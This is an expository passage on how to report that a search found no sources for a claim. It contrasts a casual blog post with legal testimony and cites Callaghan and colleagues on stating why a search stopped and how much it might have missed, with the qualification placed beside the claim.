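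"We found none" is the right report whenever the corpus has no list of documents to sample from, nobody independent is available to draw and read a sample, or a mistake would be easy to correct. Someone writing a blog post about whether a phrase appeared in print before 1950 can say where they looked and invite readers to prove them wrong. A lawyer who tells a court that a client holds no such document can't rely on inviting others to correct the claim.

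Callaghan and colleagues accept that reviewers sometimes have to stop for lack of money or time, but ask them to explain why they stopped and to report the risk of having missed studies. For a claim that no source says X, this can be as simple as "we read the first 20 results for each of six queries, and we don't know how many relevant documents such a search would miss". The qualification should be in the same sentence as the claim or right next to it, because otherwise the next person or model to summarise the report may turn "we found none" into "there are none".
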